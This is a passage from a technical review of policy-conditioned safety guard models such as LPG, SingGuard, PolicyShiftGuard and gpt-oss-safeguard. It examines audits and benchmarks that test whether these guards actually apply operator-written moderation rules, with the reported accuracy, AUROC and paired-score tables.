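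Before answering, LPG goes through ten reasoning steps without writing any words. In each step, the model's internal state at the end of the prompt becomes its next input. Four steps are for working out what the user wants and six are for finding the relevant rules. The team had a larger model, Qwen3-32B, write out this reasoning for each training example, and trained LPG to reach a similar internal state when it gives its verdict. LPG averages about 0.75 seconds per text, compared with 8.4 seconds for Qwen3-4B with written reasoning.

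The training data also discourages the model from memorizing a fixed list of rules. Each text came with a new set of four to ten rules in random order, and about 30% of the sets included rules from unrelated sources. But an unsafe text always came with the rule it broke, and the training recipe describes no examples in which that rule is missing and the correct answer becomes "safe".

Li and colleagues altered DynaBench by shuffling the rules in half of its examples and deleting the violated rules from 30% of the unsafe ones. LPG's accuracy was 73.9% on the original benchmark and 72.2% on the altered one, while DynaGuard-4B's fell from 71.8% to 59.5%. The larger DynaGuard-8B nearly matched LPG on the altered version, at 71.8%. LPG reached 96.9% on GuardSet-X, whose training portion was part of LPG's training data.

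These scores mix altered and unaltered cases, so we can't tell from them how often LPG changes its verdict when the violated rule is removed. Li and colleagues report that rate only for the other models.

### The audit of LPG

Sadhu and colleagues reported the missing figure in August 2026. They first built a benchmark in which the answer cannbe inferred from the rule alone or the case alone. In one example, a rule lets a bank run simplified checks on dormant accounts with balances up to $1,000 for retail accounts and $5,000 for institutional ones. A second version of the rule swaps the two limits. The bank has applied the simplified checks to an account that holds $2,500, so swapping the limits changes whether it complied.

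| Rule | Retail account, $2,500 | Institutional account, $2,500 |
|---|---|---|
| Retail limit $1,000, institutional limit $5,000 | violation | compliant |
| Retail limit $5,000, institutional limit $1,000 | compliant | violation |

Each rule and each case appears once with each verdict, so a detector has to use both the rule and the case. The auditors made 200 such sets of four in eight areas of regulation, including data protection, health records and cryptocurrency. A program calculated the correct labels from the numbers, and a word-counting classifier did no better than chance.

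For the removal test, the auditors took one violation from each set and gave LPG the broken rule and four irrelevant rules from other areas. LPG flagged 182 of the 200 violations. They then changed the list and reported, out of those 182, how many verdicts turned to "safe".

| Change to the list | Verdicts that turned to "safe" | Correct verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Broken rule deleted | 44.5% | safe |
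| All rules deleted | 44.5% | safe |
| Broken rule replaced by the version with swapped limits | 7.1% | safe |
| More irrelevant rules added | 2.7% | unsafe |

LPG still flagged more than half of the texts it had originally flagged when no rule on the list was relevant to them. The result was the same whether the list was empty or kept its four irrelevant rules. The second condition matters because LPG's training lists always had at least four rules, so an empty list might have distorted its output. On these texts, LPG behaved much as DynaGuard did in the earlier test, though the two rates come from different data and aren't directly comparable.

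Swapping the limits had even less effect. It made all 182 cases compliant, but LPG still flagged about 169 of them. LPG cited the right rule 91% to 95% of the time, whether it was given the full list, a shuffled list or a list with extra irrelevant rules. But the other rules came from different areas of regulation, so LPG could find the right one by matching the topic, for example by picking the only rule about bank accounts. It didn't need to check whether $2,500 was above or below the limit. A correct citation therefore doesn't show an operator that LPG applied the rule.

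The 7.1% reflects both whether LPG ignores the rules and whether it can apply a difficult one. The replacement rule permits the case at hand but differs from the original only in the positions of two numbers. To notice the difference, a guard must identify the type of account, find its limit and compare two amounts. Rules with several clauses were among the hardest for DynaGuard too. LPG may have read the rule and failed at the comparison. The deletion test avoids this difficulty, so 44.5% is the better estimate of how much LPG's flags depend on the presence of the rule.

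### The other guards and the limits of the audit

The auditors ran several other systems on all 800 combinations of rule and case. They measured AUROC, the chance that a detector scores a random violation higher than a random compliant case, which is 0.5 for guessing. They also measured how often a system got all four combinations in a set right, which guessing would do for 6.25% of sets.

| System | Had the rule | AUROC | All four right |
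|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | no | 0.500 | 0.5% or less |
| Qwen3Guard | no | 0.515 | 0.5% or less |
| LPG-4B | yes | 0.535 | 1.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, one-word verdict | yes | 0.507 | 0.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B with written reasoning | yes | 0.849 | 74.4% |

LPG's 1.0% is below the guessing rate because a guard that flags almost everything gets the two compliant cases in each set wrong. On OmniCompliance, a more conventional benchmark of rules and real cases, LPG had an AUROC of 0.943. A word-counting program that ignored whether the rule fitted the case reached 0.896 there, so LPG's high score is not good evidence that it applied the rules.

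Sadhu and colleagues call this failure "rule blindness" and claim to find it in every guard they tested. The claim means little for Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard, because the auditors never gave them the rule and describe the guards' failure as a limit of scope. The audit therefore doesn't test how well Llama Guard's custom categories work.

The last row of the table shows that the cases are solvable and the labels make sense. But the comparison is uneven, because that row covers only about 40 of the 200 sets and written reasoning uses far more computation than a one-word verdict.

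Lexsi Labs has an interest in the result because it compares the guards with its own product, a lightweight detector that reads a model's internal activations instead of its answers. But the detector also failed, with an AUROC of 0.501 on the same benchmark. On OmniCompliance, deleting the rule changed the detector's average AUROC by only 0.003.

The auditors also ran LPG on DynaBench, where its AUROC was 0.681 with the correct policy, 0.687 with a policy written for a different conversation and 0.913 with no policy. Sadhu and colleagues attribute the higher score without a policy mainly to LPG's limit of 1,024 tokens (units of text, usually a little shorter than a word). A long policy pushes out parts of the conversation, which contains most of the clues on DynaBench. An operator with a policy of several thousand words, like Bluesky's, would run into the same limit regardless of how well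 LPG follows rules.

The audit's removal test includes only one dedicated guard trained on custom policies, LPG, and all 200 test cases depend on numerical limits. LPG might do better with a rule that has no such limit, such as a ban on wine in recipes. The auditors didn't run DynaGuard, and they leave open whether it and similar guards would pass. The evidence against DynaGuard is still the 36% from Li and colleagues, who were presenting a competing guard.

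## The same content under two policies: SingGuard and PolicyShiftBench

Deleting a rule tests only whether a guard will stop flagging something. Operators also add rules, and the guard then has to flag content it used to pass. A policy-flip test covers both directions by keeping the content fixed and changing the policy so that the correct verdict changes.

Suppose the recipe site drops its alcohol rule and bans nuts instead:

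| Recipe | Old policy | New policy |
|---|---|---|
| Chicken in wine | violation | safe |
| Almond cake | safe | violation |

The new policy permits the chicken and forbids the cake, reversing the old policy on both. A guard that labels everything safe gets the chicken right under the new policy even if it ignores the policy text, but it gets the cake wrong. A guard that flags everything does the reverse. An experimenter who tests only one direction of change can therefore mistake a general bias toward one label for policy following.

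### SingGuard's four splits

SingGuard is a policy-conditioned guard that judges text, images and combinations of the two. Ant Group released it in June 2026 with a benchmark that includes 2,000 examples for testing how guards handle policy changes. Each example starts from content that is safe or unsafe under SingGuard's default taxonomy of more than 80 risk types. Language models then wrote new rules outside that taxonomy and checked which of these rules the content broke.

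The team made four splits of 500 examples each:

| Split | Verdict under the default taxonomy | Does the prompt contain a new rule that the content breaks? | Correct verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe to unsafe | unsafe | yes | unsafe |
| Safe to safe | safe | no | safe |
| Unsafe to safe (newly permitted) | unsafe | no | safe |
| Safe to unsafe (newly forbidden) | safe | yes | unsafe |

Every prompt also contains a few rules that don't apply to the content, some from the default taxonomy and some new. The default rule that forbids the unsafe content is always missing, so the newly permitted split is a form of the rule-removal test. In the unsafe-to-unsafe split the policy changes too, but a new rule forbids the same content, so the verdict stays unsafe.

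A model that judged perfectly by the default taxonomy and ignored the prompt would score 1 on the two unchanged splits and 0 on the others. A model that always answered "safe" would score 1 wherever "safe" is correct. Both would average 0.5. These are the accuracies that *SingGuard* gives for three general Qwen models and two of the guard's modes:

| Model | Unsafe to unsafe | Safe to safe | Newly permitted | Newly forbidden | Average |
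|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.524 | 0.944 | 0.738 | 0.380 | 0.647 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 0.562 | 0.952 | 0.764 | 0.406 | 0.671 |
| Qwen3-32B with reasoning | 0.648 | 0.932 | 0.736 | 0.518 | 0.709 |
| SingGuard, fast mode | 0.764 | 0.892 | 0.680 | 0.542 | 0.720 |
| SingGuard, slow mode | 0.758 | 0.916 | 0.722 | 0.570 | 0.742 |

The fast mode gives a verdict in 0.43 seconds on average. The slow mode checks the rules one at a time in writing and takes 7.28 seconds. It beats Qwen3-VL-8B by 19 points on newly forbidden content and trails it by 1.6 points on newly permitted content.

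### Correcting for the lean towards "safe"

Qwen3-VL-8B scored well wherever the correct verdict was "safe" and badly wherever it was "unsafe". It did better on newly permitted content (0.738) than on the unsafe-to-unsafe split (0.524), where the default verdict is still correct. This doesn't quite fit the paper's account that the Qwen models do well when the correct verdict matches the default and worse when the policy changes it.

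The two unchanged splits give an estimate of this lean. Half of their examples are violations, so a neutral guard should flag about half. Qwen3-VL-8B flagged 52.4% of the violations and 5.6% of the rest, or 29% overall. SingGuard's slow mode flagged 75.8% of the violations and 8.4% of the rest, or 42% overall. Both lean towards "safe", and Qwen leans further. Qwen's lead of eight examples out of 500 on newly permitted content is therefore not evidence that it applies policies better.

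A fairer comparison measures how much more often a model flags one kind of content when the prompt contains a rule against it than when it doesn't. The model's general tendency to flag content or let it pass affects both rates.

| Model | Harmful by default: without a matching rule, then with one | Harmless by default: without a matching rule, then with one |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 26.2%, 52.4% | 5.6%, 38.0% |
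| Qwen3-32B with reasoning | 26.4%, 64.8% | 6.8%, 51.8% |
| SingGuard, slow mode | 27.8%, 75.8% | 8.4%, 57.0% |

All three models respond to the rule. Adding it raises Qwen3-VL-8B's flagging rate by 26 percentage points on harmful content and 32 on harmless content, and SingGuard's by 48 and 49. A model that rarely flags anything has less room to show a difference, so part of this gap could come from how readily each model flags content in general. The statistic *d′* ("d-prime") allows for this by assuming that a model's scores follow bell curves and measuring the distance between the curves with and without the rule. On harmful content, *d′* is 0.70 for Qwen and 1.29 for SingGuard; on harmless content, it is 1.28 and 1.56. SingGuard still responds more strongly to the rule, but its lead on harmless content is smaller than the raw rates suggest.

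The table also shows the prior. When no rule in the prompt applies, harmful and harmless content should both pass, but Qwen3-VL-8B flags harmful content 21 points more often than harmless content, and SingGuard 19 points more often. Some of this gap may come from labeling mistakes, because language models decided which rules applied. Still, SingGuard's gap is only slightly smaller, so although it seems to have become much better at enforcing new rules, it doesn't seem to have improved at ignoring old ones.

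That is a little surprising, since its training covered both directions. The team edited the rules applied to labelled content, for instance by adding an exemption or widening a ban, and recalculated the correct verdict each time. Supervised training gave an average of 0.709 on the four splits, and reinforcement learning on a mix with many such policy changes raised it to 0.742. Language models wrote the new rules in both the training data and the benchmark, so SingGuard may do less well on rules that human operators write.

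### PolicyShiftBench: scoring both verdicts together

SingGuard's averages don't show how often a model judges the same item correctly under both policies. *PolicyShiftGuard* (Song, Xu and colleagues, July 2026) introduced a benchmark, PolicyShiftBench, that measures this directly. It has 2,000 prompts but only 265 images, and nearly every image is acceptable under some of its prompts and forbidden under others.

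The team separated what an image shows from whether a policy allows it. Three vision models recorded facts about each image, such as whether it shows a real weapon, a toy weapon or a combat sport, and a majority vote settled disagreements. A program then applied each policy as a logical rule. The policy for a general social network blocks real graphic violence unless it is part of news, history or a combat sport. The policy for a children's platform blocks combat sports, toy guns and lightsabers. A photograph of a boxing match therefore passes under the first policy and fails under the second, so a model can't classify it correctly from the image alone.

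Each prompt contains seven such policies, one for each risk category, and an image is unsafe if any of them blocks it. People who judged samples without seeing the labels agreed with the labels 88% to 90% of the time, which gives a rough upper limit for the models' accuracy.

The benchmark's main measure is the Policy Shift Score. It groups prompts that share an image and a target category, then forms every pair in which one correct answer is "safe" and the other "unsafe". A pair counts only if the model gets both right. If the boxing photograph appears under two policies that allow it and three that don't, there are six pairs. A model that is right about one of the two and two of the three gets 1 × 2 = 2 pairs, so it scores 33% with an accuracy of 60%. A model that always flags the photograph also has an accuracy of 60% but scores 0. Tossing a coin for each verdict would score about 25%.

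Sixteen of the policies appear in the training data for the team's own guard, PolicyShiftGuard, and twelve do not. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Training policies: accuracy | Training policies: paired score | Held-out policies: accuracy | Held-out policies: paired score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 54.5 | 9.5 | 50.7 | 0.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 66.2 | 32.1 | 58.0 | 22.6 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 52.0 | 2.0 | 50.7 | 1.1 |
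| GuardReasoner-VL-3B | 52.1 | 4.2 | 52.3 | 2.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 66.6 | 42.7 | 68.9 | 48.4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 70.1 | 45.4 | 78.3 | 55.9 |
| PolicyShiftGuard-7B | 86.3 | 73.8 | 69.9 | 70.4 |

None of the six existing guards the team tested had a paired score above 11 on either set of policies. They do worse than random guessing, which would sometimes change the answer when the policy changes, because they mostly give the same answer under both policies.

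The paired score also reveals a guard's tendency to flag or pass most prompts, which F1 hides. On the training policies, GuardReasoner-VL-3B has an F1 of 63.6 and Llama Guard 4 has 29.2. Their F1 and accuracy imply that GuardReasoner flagged about 82% of the prompts and Llama Guard about 18%. GuardReasoner has the higher F1 because it flags most prompts, which raises F1 when half the prompts are violations. Neither guard changed its verdict much with the policy.

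Larger general models did better, and reasoning also helped. With reasoning, Qwen3.5-35B's average paired score rose from 18.6 to 29.8, but its time per image rose from about a tenth of a second to 13 seconds.

### Policies that PolicyShiftGuard had not seen

PolicyShiftGuard-7B is 16 points less accurate on the held-out policies than on its training policies, and the 3B version is 26 points less accurate. Human judges and Gemini 3 Flash both did better on the held-out policies, so those policies aren't harder in general. The drop probably reflects how much the guards had learned about particular policies. On the held-out policies, Gemini's accuracy is 78.3% and PolicyShiftGuard-7B's is 69.9%.

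On the paired score, however, PolicyShiftGuard-7B drops only from 73.8 to 70.4 and stays well ahead of Gemini. But 70.4 is higher than the guard's own accuracy. That can't happen within a single group of prompts, because getting a pair right requires two correct answers, so the paired score must weight prompts differently than accuracy does. One likely reason is that three of the seven categories, including nudity and privacy, have just one held-out policy each. The rule in those categories never changes, and they account for 294 of the 1,000 held-out prompts. The accuracy figures are the safer guide to how the guard would treat an operator's new policy.

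The guard's training had two stages. Supervised training came first, with the policies in shuffled order. The team then used 1,908 pairs of prompts with the same image, one with a policy that blocks it and one with a policy that allows it, and added a penalty for each pair:

penalty = max(0, *m* − (*s*_block − *s*_allow))

Here *s*_block is the model's score for "unsafe" under the blocking policy, *s*_allow is its score under the permissive one, and *m* is the margin the team wants between them. A model that ignores the policy gives the same score under both and receives a penalty of *m*. The penalty falls to zero once the gap reaches *m*.

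Song and colleagues tested what this penalty adds by training on the same pairs without it. The 7B model's average F1 was then 59.2 instead of 76.9, lower than the 72.9 it had reached before the second stage. The full second stage raised the paired score on held-out policies from 57.5 to 70.4 but lowered it on the training policies from 83.1 to 73.8, which is a reasonable trade for an operator who expects to rewrite their policies.

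### SafeEditBench: training under one policy, testing under another

In March 2026, Piao and colleagues measured how training on a single policy affects how a model performs under others. Their benchmark, SafeEditBench, pairs unsafe images with edited versions, for a total of about 120 images. An image editor changed only the offending detail, for example by turning a weapon into a camera. People then labelled every image under five policies, from L1, which no image violates, to L5, which forbids even a kiss and which 59% of the images violate.

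The team fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B on one policy at a time and tested it on all five. The L1 column shows accuracy because L1 has no violations, and the other columns show F1.

| Training | L1 | L2 | L3 | L4 | L5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.5 | 20.6 | 37.4 | 70.9 | 70.3 |
| On L1 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| On L4 | 62.7 | 14.6 | 41.0 | 73.7 | 58.4 |
| On L5 | 40.7 | 19.2 | 41.0 | 73.0 | 84.4 |

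The dramatic results in the L1 row show little, because nothing violates the L1 policy. Every training label is "safe", and a model can learn to give that answer without reading its input. The other rows are better evidence. Training on L4 raised the L4 score by 3 points and lowered the L5 score by 12. Training on L5 raised the L5 score by 14 points and the L3 and L4 scores slightly, but lowered L1 by 7 and L2 by 1, drops that Piao and colleagues call severe.

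Much of this comes from a change in how readily the models pass images. L1 permits everything, so accuracy under it is the share of images that the model passes. Training on L4 raised that share from 47% to 63%, and training on the stricter L5 lowered it to 41%. Each model kept some of its training policy's strictness when tested under L1.

Even the untrained model flagged more than half the images under L1, and QwenGuard-7B, a guard trained on a fixed visual taxonomy, flagged 84%. Llama Guard flagged none, which gave it a perfect L1 score, but it scored zero on L2, L3 and L5, so its L1 score isn't evidence that it applied the policy. High L5 scores also call for caution, because flagging every image would give an F1 of about 74 there.

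Reinforcement learning on a single policy changed the model less. The model gained at most 4 points on the training policy and lost at most about 5 on any other. The team's guard, SafeGuard-VL, averaged 45.6 over the five policies after reinforcement learning, below the untrained model's 48.7. Adding edited image pairs to its training raised its average to 49.4. PolicyShiftGuard-7B, which starts from the same base model, scored 61.7 on this benchmark in Song and colleagues' tests. This is evidence that training on contrasting policies carries over to policies another team has written.

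### Changed verdicts when the meaning stays the same

Guards also change their verdicts for trivial reasons, so a verdict that changes with the policy may not be a response to it. In *Guarding the Meaning*, Pinneri and Louizos (2025) measured how often verdicts change when only the wording of the content does. They had a language model paraphrase replies based on ToxiGen, a dataset of prompts about hate speech, and kept the paraphrases that the same model judged equivalent. Six guards, including two sizes of Llama Guard 3, then scored each original and its paraphrases.

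The table shows how many originals had at least one paraphrase with the opposite verdict. The guards' scores run from 0 (unsafe) to 1 (safe).

| Score of the original | Lowest rate among the six guards | Highest rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 to 1, confidently safe | 0.06% | 0.80% |
| Between 0.25 and 0.75 | 23.6% | 83.3% |
| 0 to 0.25, confidently unsafe | 35.7% | 75.0% |

Some of the confidently unsafe figures probably rest on very few texts. Three of the six guards have rates of exactly 50%, 60% and 75%, which could come from as few as two, five and four texts. Also, a text counts if the verdict changes on just one of its several paraphrases, so the chance that any single rewording changes the verdict is lower than these rates.

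Some of the paraphrases changed the meaning. Pinneri and Louizos tested the judging model on a standard set of sentence pairs with human similarity ratings, and only 64% of the pairs it accepted met their similarity threshold. They could raise that share by accepting only its most confident answers. One of their examples turns "Don't let anyone in" into "Prevent any unauthorized access", and Llama Guard 3's score rises from 0.21 to 0.90. The paraphrase allows authorized people in, so a different verdict may be justified.

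With those reservations, the results suggest that rewording a text almost never changes a guard's verdict if the guard is confident that the text is safe. Random instability is therefore a poor explanation for the rise in Qwen3-VL-8B's flagging of harmless content from 6% to 38% under new rules. Verdicts of "unsafe" seem less stable, so when a guard passes harmful content after the rule against it is removed, some of those verdicts might have changed even if the rule had stayed.

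Training a guard to be consistent can make it favour one verdict again. When Pinneri and Louizos trained guards to give every paraphrase the group's average score, verdicts rarely changed between paraphrases, but largely because the guards moved towards calling everything safe. Accuracy on a separate safety benchmark fell slightly. When the target was instead usually set closer to the less safe scores, verdicts changed more often than with the average, but accuracy improved by 2 to 3 points on average.

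These paraphrases change the content, while a policy-flip test changes the rules, so the two rates can't simply be subtracted. A matching control would reword the policy without changing what it forbids. Li and colleagues did something close to this when they shuffled the order of the rules.

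## gpt-oss-safeguard: reasoning from a written policy

OpenAI built gpt-oss-safeguard, released in October 2025, to reason in writing about the policy before it labels a text. Llama Guard gives its verdict in a word or two, while DynaGuard and SingGuard can write out their reasoning if the operator wants it.

gpt-oss-safeguard comes in two sizes, with 20 and 120 billion parameters. Both are fine-tuned versions of gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight general reasoning models, and handle only text. The operator puts the policy in the system message and the content to judge in the user message. The model outputs its reasoning in one channel and the label in another. The operator can set the reasoning effort to low, medium or high.

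### Training on policies

Unlike a classifier trained on labelled texts, gpt-oss-safeguard needs no new labelled examples or retraining when the operator changes the policy. OpenAI recommends this approach when a type of harm is new or changing, when the subject is too nuanced for a small classifier, when the operator has few examples, or when the quality of the model's labels matters more than speed.

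One advantage of labels is that they can include decisions nobody wrote down. If the site's moderators have always allowed wine vinegar, a classifier can learn this from their past decisions, but a model that works from the policy needs the exception in writing. This may partly explain why classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard, a limit OpenAI acknowledges.

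OpenAI first developed the approach for an internal tool called Safety Reasoner. To teach the model to reason from a policy to a verdict, OpenAI used reinforcement learning on labelling tasks, rewarding verdicts that matched those of human experts. But a model could also earn the reward by learning how OpenAI's experts usually judge a topic, and it would then depend less on the policy. Training on conflicting policies would make this shortcut harder. OpenAI doesn't report how many policies the training covered or whether any conflicted.

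Safety Reasoner lets OpenAI change its policies faster than it could retrain a classifier. When OpenAI launches a new model, it often starts with strict policies and adjusts them as it learns more about the risks. In some recent launches, safety reasoning used up to 16% of the total compute. To reduce this in areas such as biology and self-harm, OpenAI first uses small, fast classifiers to pick out the relevant content, and Safety Reasoner reviews only that. In some cases it runs in the background, so users don't wait for its verdict.

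### All verdicts right at once

In OpenAI's main test, a model receives a text with several policies at once and gives a verdict under each policy. OpenAI uses "multi-policy accuracy" to mean the share of texts for which the model gets every verdict right.

OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports the results, along with F1 on two public datasets, ToxicChat and the moderation dataset that Inan and colleagues used to test Llama Guard. The comparison also includes gpt-5-thinking, the reasoning version of GPT-5.

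| Model | Multi-policy accuracy | OpenAI moderation set, F1 | ToxicChat, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 32.1% | 78.7% | 75.9% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% | 82.9% | 79.9% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 32.5% | 80.4% | 76.7% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% | 82.9% | 79.3% |
| gpt-5-thinking | 43.2% | 79.8% | 81.0% |
| Safety Reasoner | 52.2% | 82.8% | 81.3% |

The comparison with gpt-oss is the most informative because it shows what policy training added to the same base model. Multi-policy accuracy rose by 11.5 percentage points for the 20B model and 13.8 for the 120B model. Size mattered much less, as the trained 20B model beat the untrained 120B model by 11 points.

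The scores look low partly because the measure is strict. If a model gets each verdict right with probability *p*, independently of the others, it gets all *k* verdicts right with probability *pᵏ*. OpenAI doesn't say how many policies each text had. With five policies per text, a multi-policy accuracy of 46.3% would mean about 86% of individual verdicts were right, and 32.5% would mean about 80%.

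The 20B model leads gpt-5-thinking by only 0.4 points, and OpenAI gives no sample size or error margin for this test, so the two are best treated as tied. OpenAI still finds the result surprising for such small models.

The main weakness is that the test set is internal, so outsiders can't inspect its texts, policies or labels. OpenAI also doesn't say whether the test policies appeared in training. If they did, part of the gain could come from familiarity with them, as also seems to have happened with PolicyShiftGuard.

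On the public datasets, policy training raised F1 by only 2.5 to 4.2 points. Both datasets cover familiar harms, so they are weak tests of policy following, as they were for Llama Guard. OpenAI did not change the policy while keeping the texts the same in any of the three tests.

### Writing the policy

OpenAI wrote its user guide with ROOST, an organization that develops open-source tools for online safety. The guide recommends dividing a policy into instructions, definitions, criteria for violating and safe content, and four to six short examples close to the boundary. The recipe site's alcohol policy might look like this:

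```
INSTRUCTIONS
Decide whether the text breaks the alcohol policy.
Answer 1 (violation), 0 (safe) or "review".

DEFINITIONS
Alcoholic drink: beer, cider, wine, spirits or liqueur.

VIOLATES (1)
Any reference to an alcoholic drink, including its use
as an ingredient, even if no alcohol remains.

SAFE (0)
Vinegar made from wine or cider.
Drinks described as alcohol-free.

REVIEW
Drinks sold both with and without alcohol, such as
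ginger beer, if the text doesn't specify which.

Answer only 1, 0 or "review".

EXAMPLES
"Steam the mussels in dry cider."            1
"Flame the pears in brandy."                 1
"Dress the leaves with red wine vinegar."    0
"Serve with alcohol-free beer."              0
```

The "review" option follows the guide's advice to send ambiguous cases to a person. The guide also warns against words like "generally" and "usually", and recommends stating which rule takes priority when two conflict. Its sample policy on dangerous challenges includes closely matched examples. Asking where to buy Benadryl, an allergy medicine, is allowed, but asking where to buy it "to try the challenge" is a violation.

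According to the guide, early testing suggests that policies work best at 400 to 600 tokens, or roughly 300 to 450 words, though the model can give reasonable results at about 10,000 tokens. Bluesky's policy would fit within 10,000 tokens, but Meta's would not. For long policies, the guide suggests compressing each category to 300 to 600 tokens.

An operator who shortens a policy may cut the exceptions that distinguish its rules from an ordinary notion of harm. Detailed rules raised scores in the Bluesky experiment, though that experiment used other models. The guide reports no scores for policies of different lengths, so an operator has to test a short version against a long one.

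Several policies can share one prompt, but each additional policy causes what the guide calls a "small but meaningful" loss of accuracy. Running each policy separately should avoid the loss but requires one call per policy.

The choice of policy can affect a benchmark score more than the training does. With OpenAI's short prompt, gpt-oss-safeguard-20b scored 79.9% on ToxicChat. In *YuFeng-XGuard* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a paper about Alibaba's own guard, the same model scored 71.0% with that guard's labelling standards as the policy. This 8.9-point gap is more than twice the 4.0 points that policy training had added, although other settings may also have differed. The lower score isn't necessarily a failure, because ToxicChat has its own definition of toxicity, and a guard that correctly applied Alibaba's standards would sometimes disagree with its labels.

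### What reasoning adds

gpt-oss already reasons before it answers, so OpenAI's comparison doesn't show the value of reasoning. Sreedhar, Rebedea and Parisien at Nvidia tested that value in *Safety Through Reasoning* (2025) by training Llama 3.1 8B on the same safety data with and without written reasoning. DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model, wrote the reasoning for the training examples.

They then tested the guards on two sets of custom policies. DynaGuardrail, which is separate from the DynaGuard project, covers general safety, attempts to hijack a model's instructions, and bans on financial and tax advice. CoSApien covers settings where the usual safety rules may not apply, such as games that allow slurs or film work that needs graphic descriptions. The table shows F1 scores.

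| Llama 3.1 8B | DynaGuardrail | CoSApien | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guard training | 0.746 | 0.822 | 0.788 |
| Trained without reasoning | 0.871 | 0.818 | 0.845 |
| Trained with full reasoning | 0.876 | 0.882 | 0.878 |
| Trained with one-sentence reasoning | 0.876 | 0.837 | 0.854 |
| Two-mode model, reasoning off | 0.877 | 0.832 | 0.855 |
| Two-mode model, reasoning on | 0.870 | 0.865 | 0.868 |

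Sreedhar and colleagues report that reasoning improves performance on custom policies by 3% to 4%. Nearly all of the gain comes from CoSApien, where the policies can contradict the safety rules used in training. Guard training without reasoning raised the DynaGuardrail score by 0.125 but barely changed the CoSApien score. Reasoning therefore helped most when the operator's rules conflicted with an ordinary notion of harm, which is the situation that matters most for a custom policy.

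The CoSApien scores are also less certain. In language learning, one of the five settings, different models scored 0.944, 0.973 and 1.000. Those scores would fit a test with as few as 18 violations, where a single false alarm lowers F1 by almost 0.03. The reasoning model's average on CoSApien also varied between runs, with a standard deviation of 0.020.

The benefit nearly disappeared with a smaller base model, Gemma-3-4B. Reasoning raised its CoSApien score from 0.818 to 0.837 but lowered its DynaGuardrail score from 0.844 to 0.830, so the average rose only from 0.831 to 0.834. One-sentence reasoning did slightly better than full reasoning, at 0.840. Sreedhar and colleagues say the trends are the same for both base models, but the Gemma results on custom policies give little support for that.

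### Two modes in one model

The two-mode model can answer with or without reasoning. Sreedhar and colleagues trained it on a random half of the examples with reasoning and on the other half without. They put a marker at the start of each prompt to show which kind of answer to give, and the operator uses the same marker to choose a mode. DynaGuard was trained to switch modes in a similar way.

Even with reasoning off, the two-mode model scored 0.010 higher on custom policies than the model never trained on reasoning, so some of the benefit seems to come from training on written reasoning. Turning reasoning on added another 0.013. Sreedhar and colleagues suggest leaving it off when the taxonomy matches the one used in training and turning it on for new or altered policies.

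A different kind of training data helped about as much. The team added conversations, each with its own instructions, in which a chatbot has to stay within certain topics. This raised the average score on custom policies from 0.871 to 0.893 for a reasoning model trained on 5,000 safety examples. The one-sentence model reached 0.876 with the same addition, about level with full reasoning on safety data alone. An operator may therefore get much of the benefit of long reasoning from more varied training data.

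The one-sentence version's reasoning averages about 15 tokens, compared with 300 for the full version. Without reasoning, the guard took 0.019 seconds per text. One sentence of reasoning added 35% to that time, and full reasoning added 171%, which brought it to about 0.05 seconds.

These times come from processing many texts in parallel on eight powerful graphics processors, so they indicate how much computing is needed better than how long one user would wait. In Li and colleagues' tests, a reasoning model that handled one text at a time took several seconds per text.

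Other teams have tried to automate the choice of when to reason or to reduce the written reasoning. In one mode of *AdaGuard* (October 2026), the guard predicts how hard each policy is to apply to the text and writes reasoning only for the hard ones. The paper claims the same accuracy as full reasoning with much less computation. *RealGuard* (2026) replaces written reasoning with internal steps, much as LPG does, and reports using 82 to 167 times fewer reasoning tokens.

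### New and altered categories in YuFeng-XGuard

YuFeng-XGuard has 28 default categories. Operators can add a category, or widen or narrow an existing one, in the prompt for the larger of its two versions, which has eight billion parameters. To train this ability, Lin and colleagues had a language model write rules for texts that already had a verdict, with some rules keeping the verdict and others reversing it.

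The guard was tested on two custom benchmarks. The first adds new rules for an online shop, such as a ban on goods that infringe intellectual property. The second changes the scope of existing categories. Each cell in the table gives recall, precision and F1.

| Model | New shop rules | Changed scope |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.32 / 0.99 / 0.49 | 0.04 / 0.50 / 0.07 |
| Qwen3-8B with reasoning | 0.86 / 1.00 / 0.92 | 0.96 / 0.56 / 0.71 |
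| Qwen3-32B | 0.72 / 0.92 / 0.81 | 0.95 / 0.50 / 0.66 |
| Qwen3-32B with reasoning | 0.91 / 0.99 / 0.95 | 0.96 / 0.64 / 0.77 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 0.64 / 0.99 / 0.77 | 0.95 / 0.52 / 0.67 |
| YuFeng-XGuard | 0.84 / 0.99 / 0.91 | 0.89 / 0.65 / 0.75 |

Reasoning improved both Qwen3 models on both benchmarks, and the gains were much larger for Qwen3-8B than those in Nvidia's study. Nvidia compared two trained guards, whereas Qwen3-8B had no guard training and missed most violations without reasoning. YuFeng-XGuard, which also builds on Qwen3, came close to the reasoning models without writing anything before its verdict. Training on changing policies can apparently replace much of the reasoning, at least for rules like those in the training data.

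The F1 scores for changed scope are less impressive than they look. If half the texts in that benchmark are violations, flagging everything would give an F1 of 0.67, the same as gpt-oss-safeguard's score. A balanced set would also explain why Qwen3-8B, which flagged very little, and Qwen3-32B, which flagged a lot, both had a precision of 0.50 without reasoning. If the set is balanced, gpt-oss-safeguard flagged 95% of the violations but also about 88% of the permitted texts, compared with about 48% of permitted texts for YuFeng-XGuard and about 54% for Qwen3-32B with reasoning.

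All three would then often flag permitted texts. Some of the false alarms may come from texts that a narrowed category no longer covers, which would mean the old definition still influenced the verdict. Lin and colleagues don't report separate scores for widened and narrowed categories, so the table doesn't show whether this happened.

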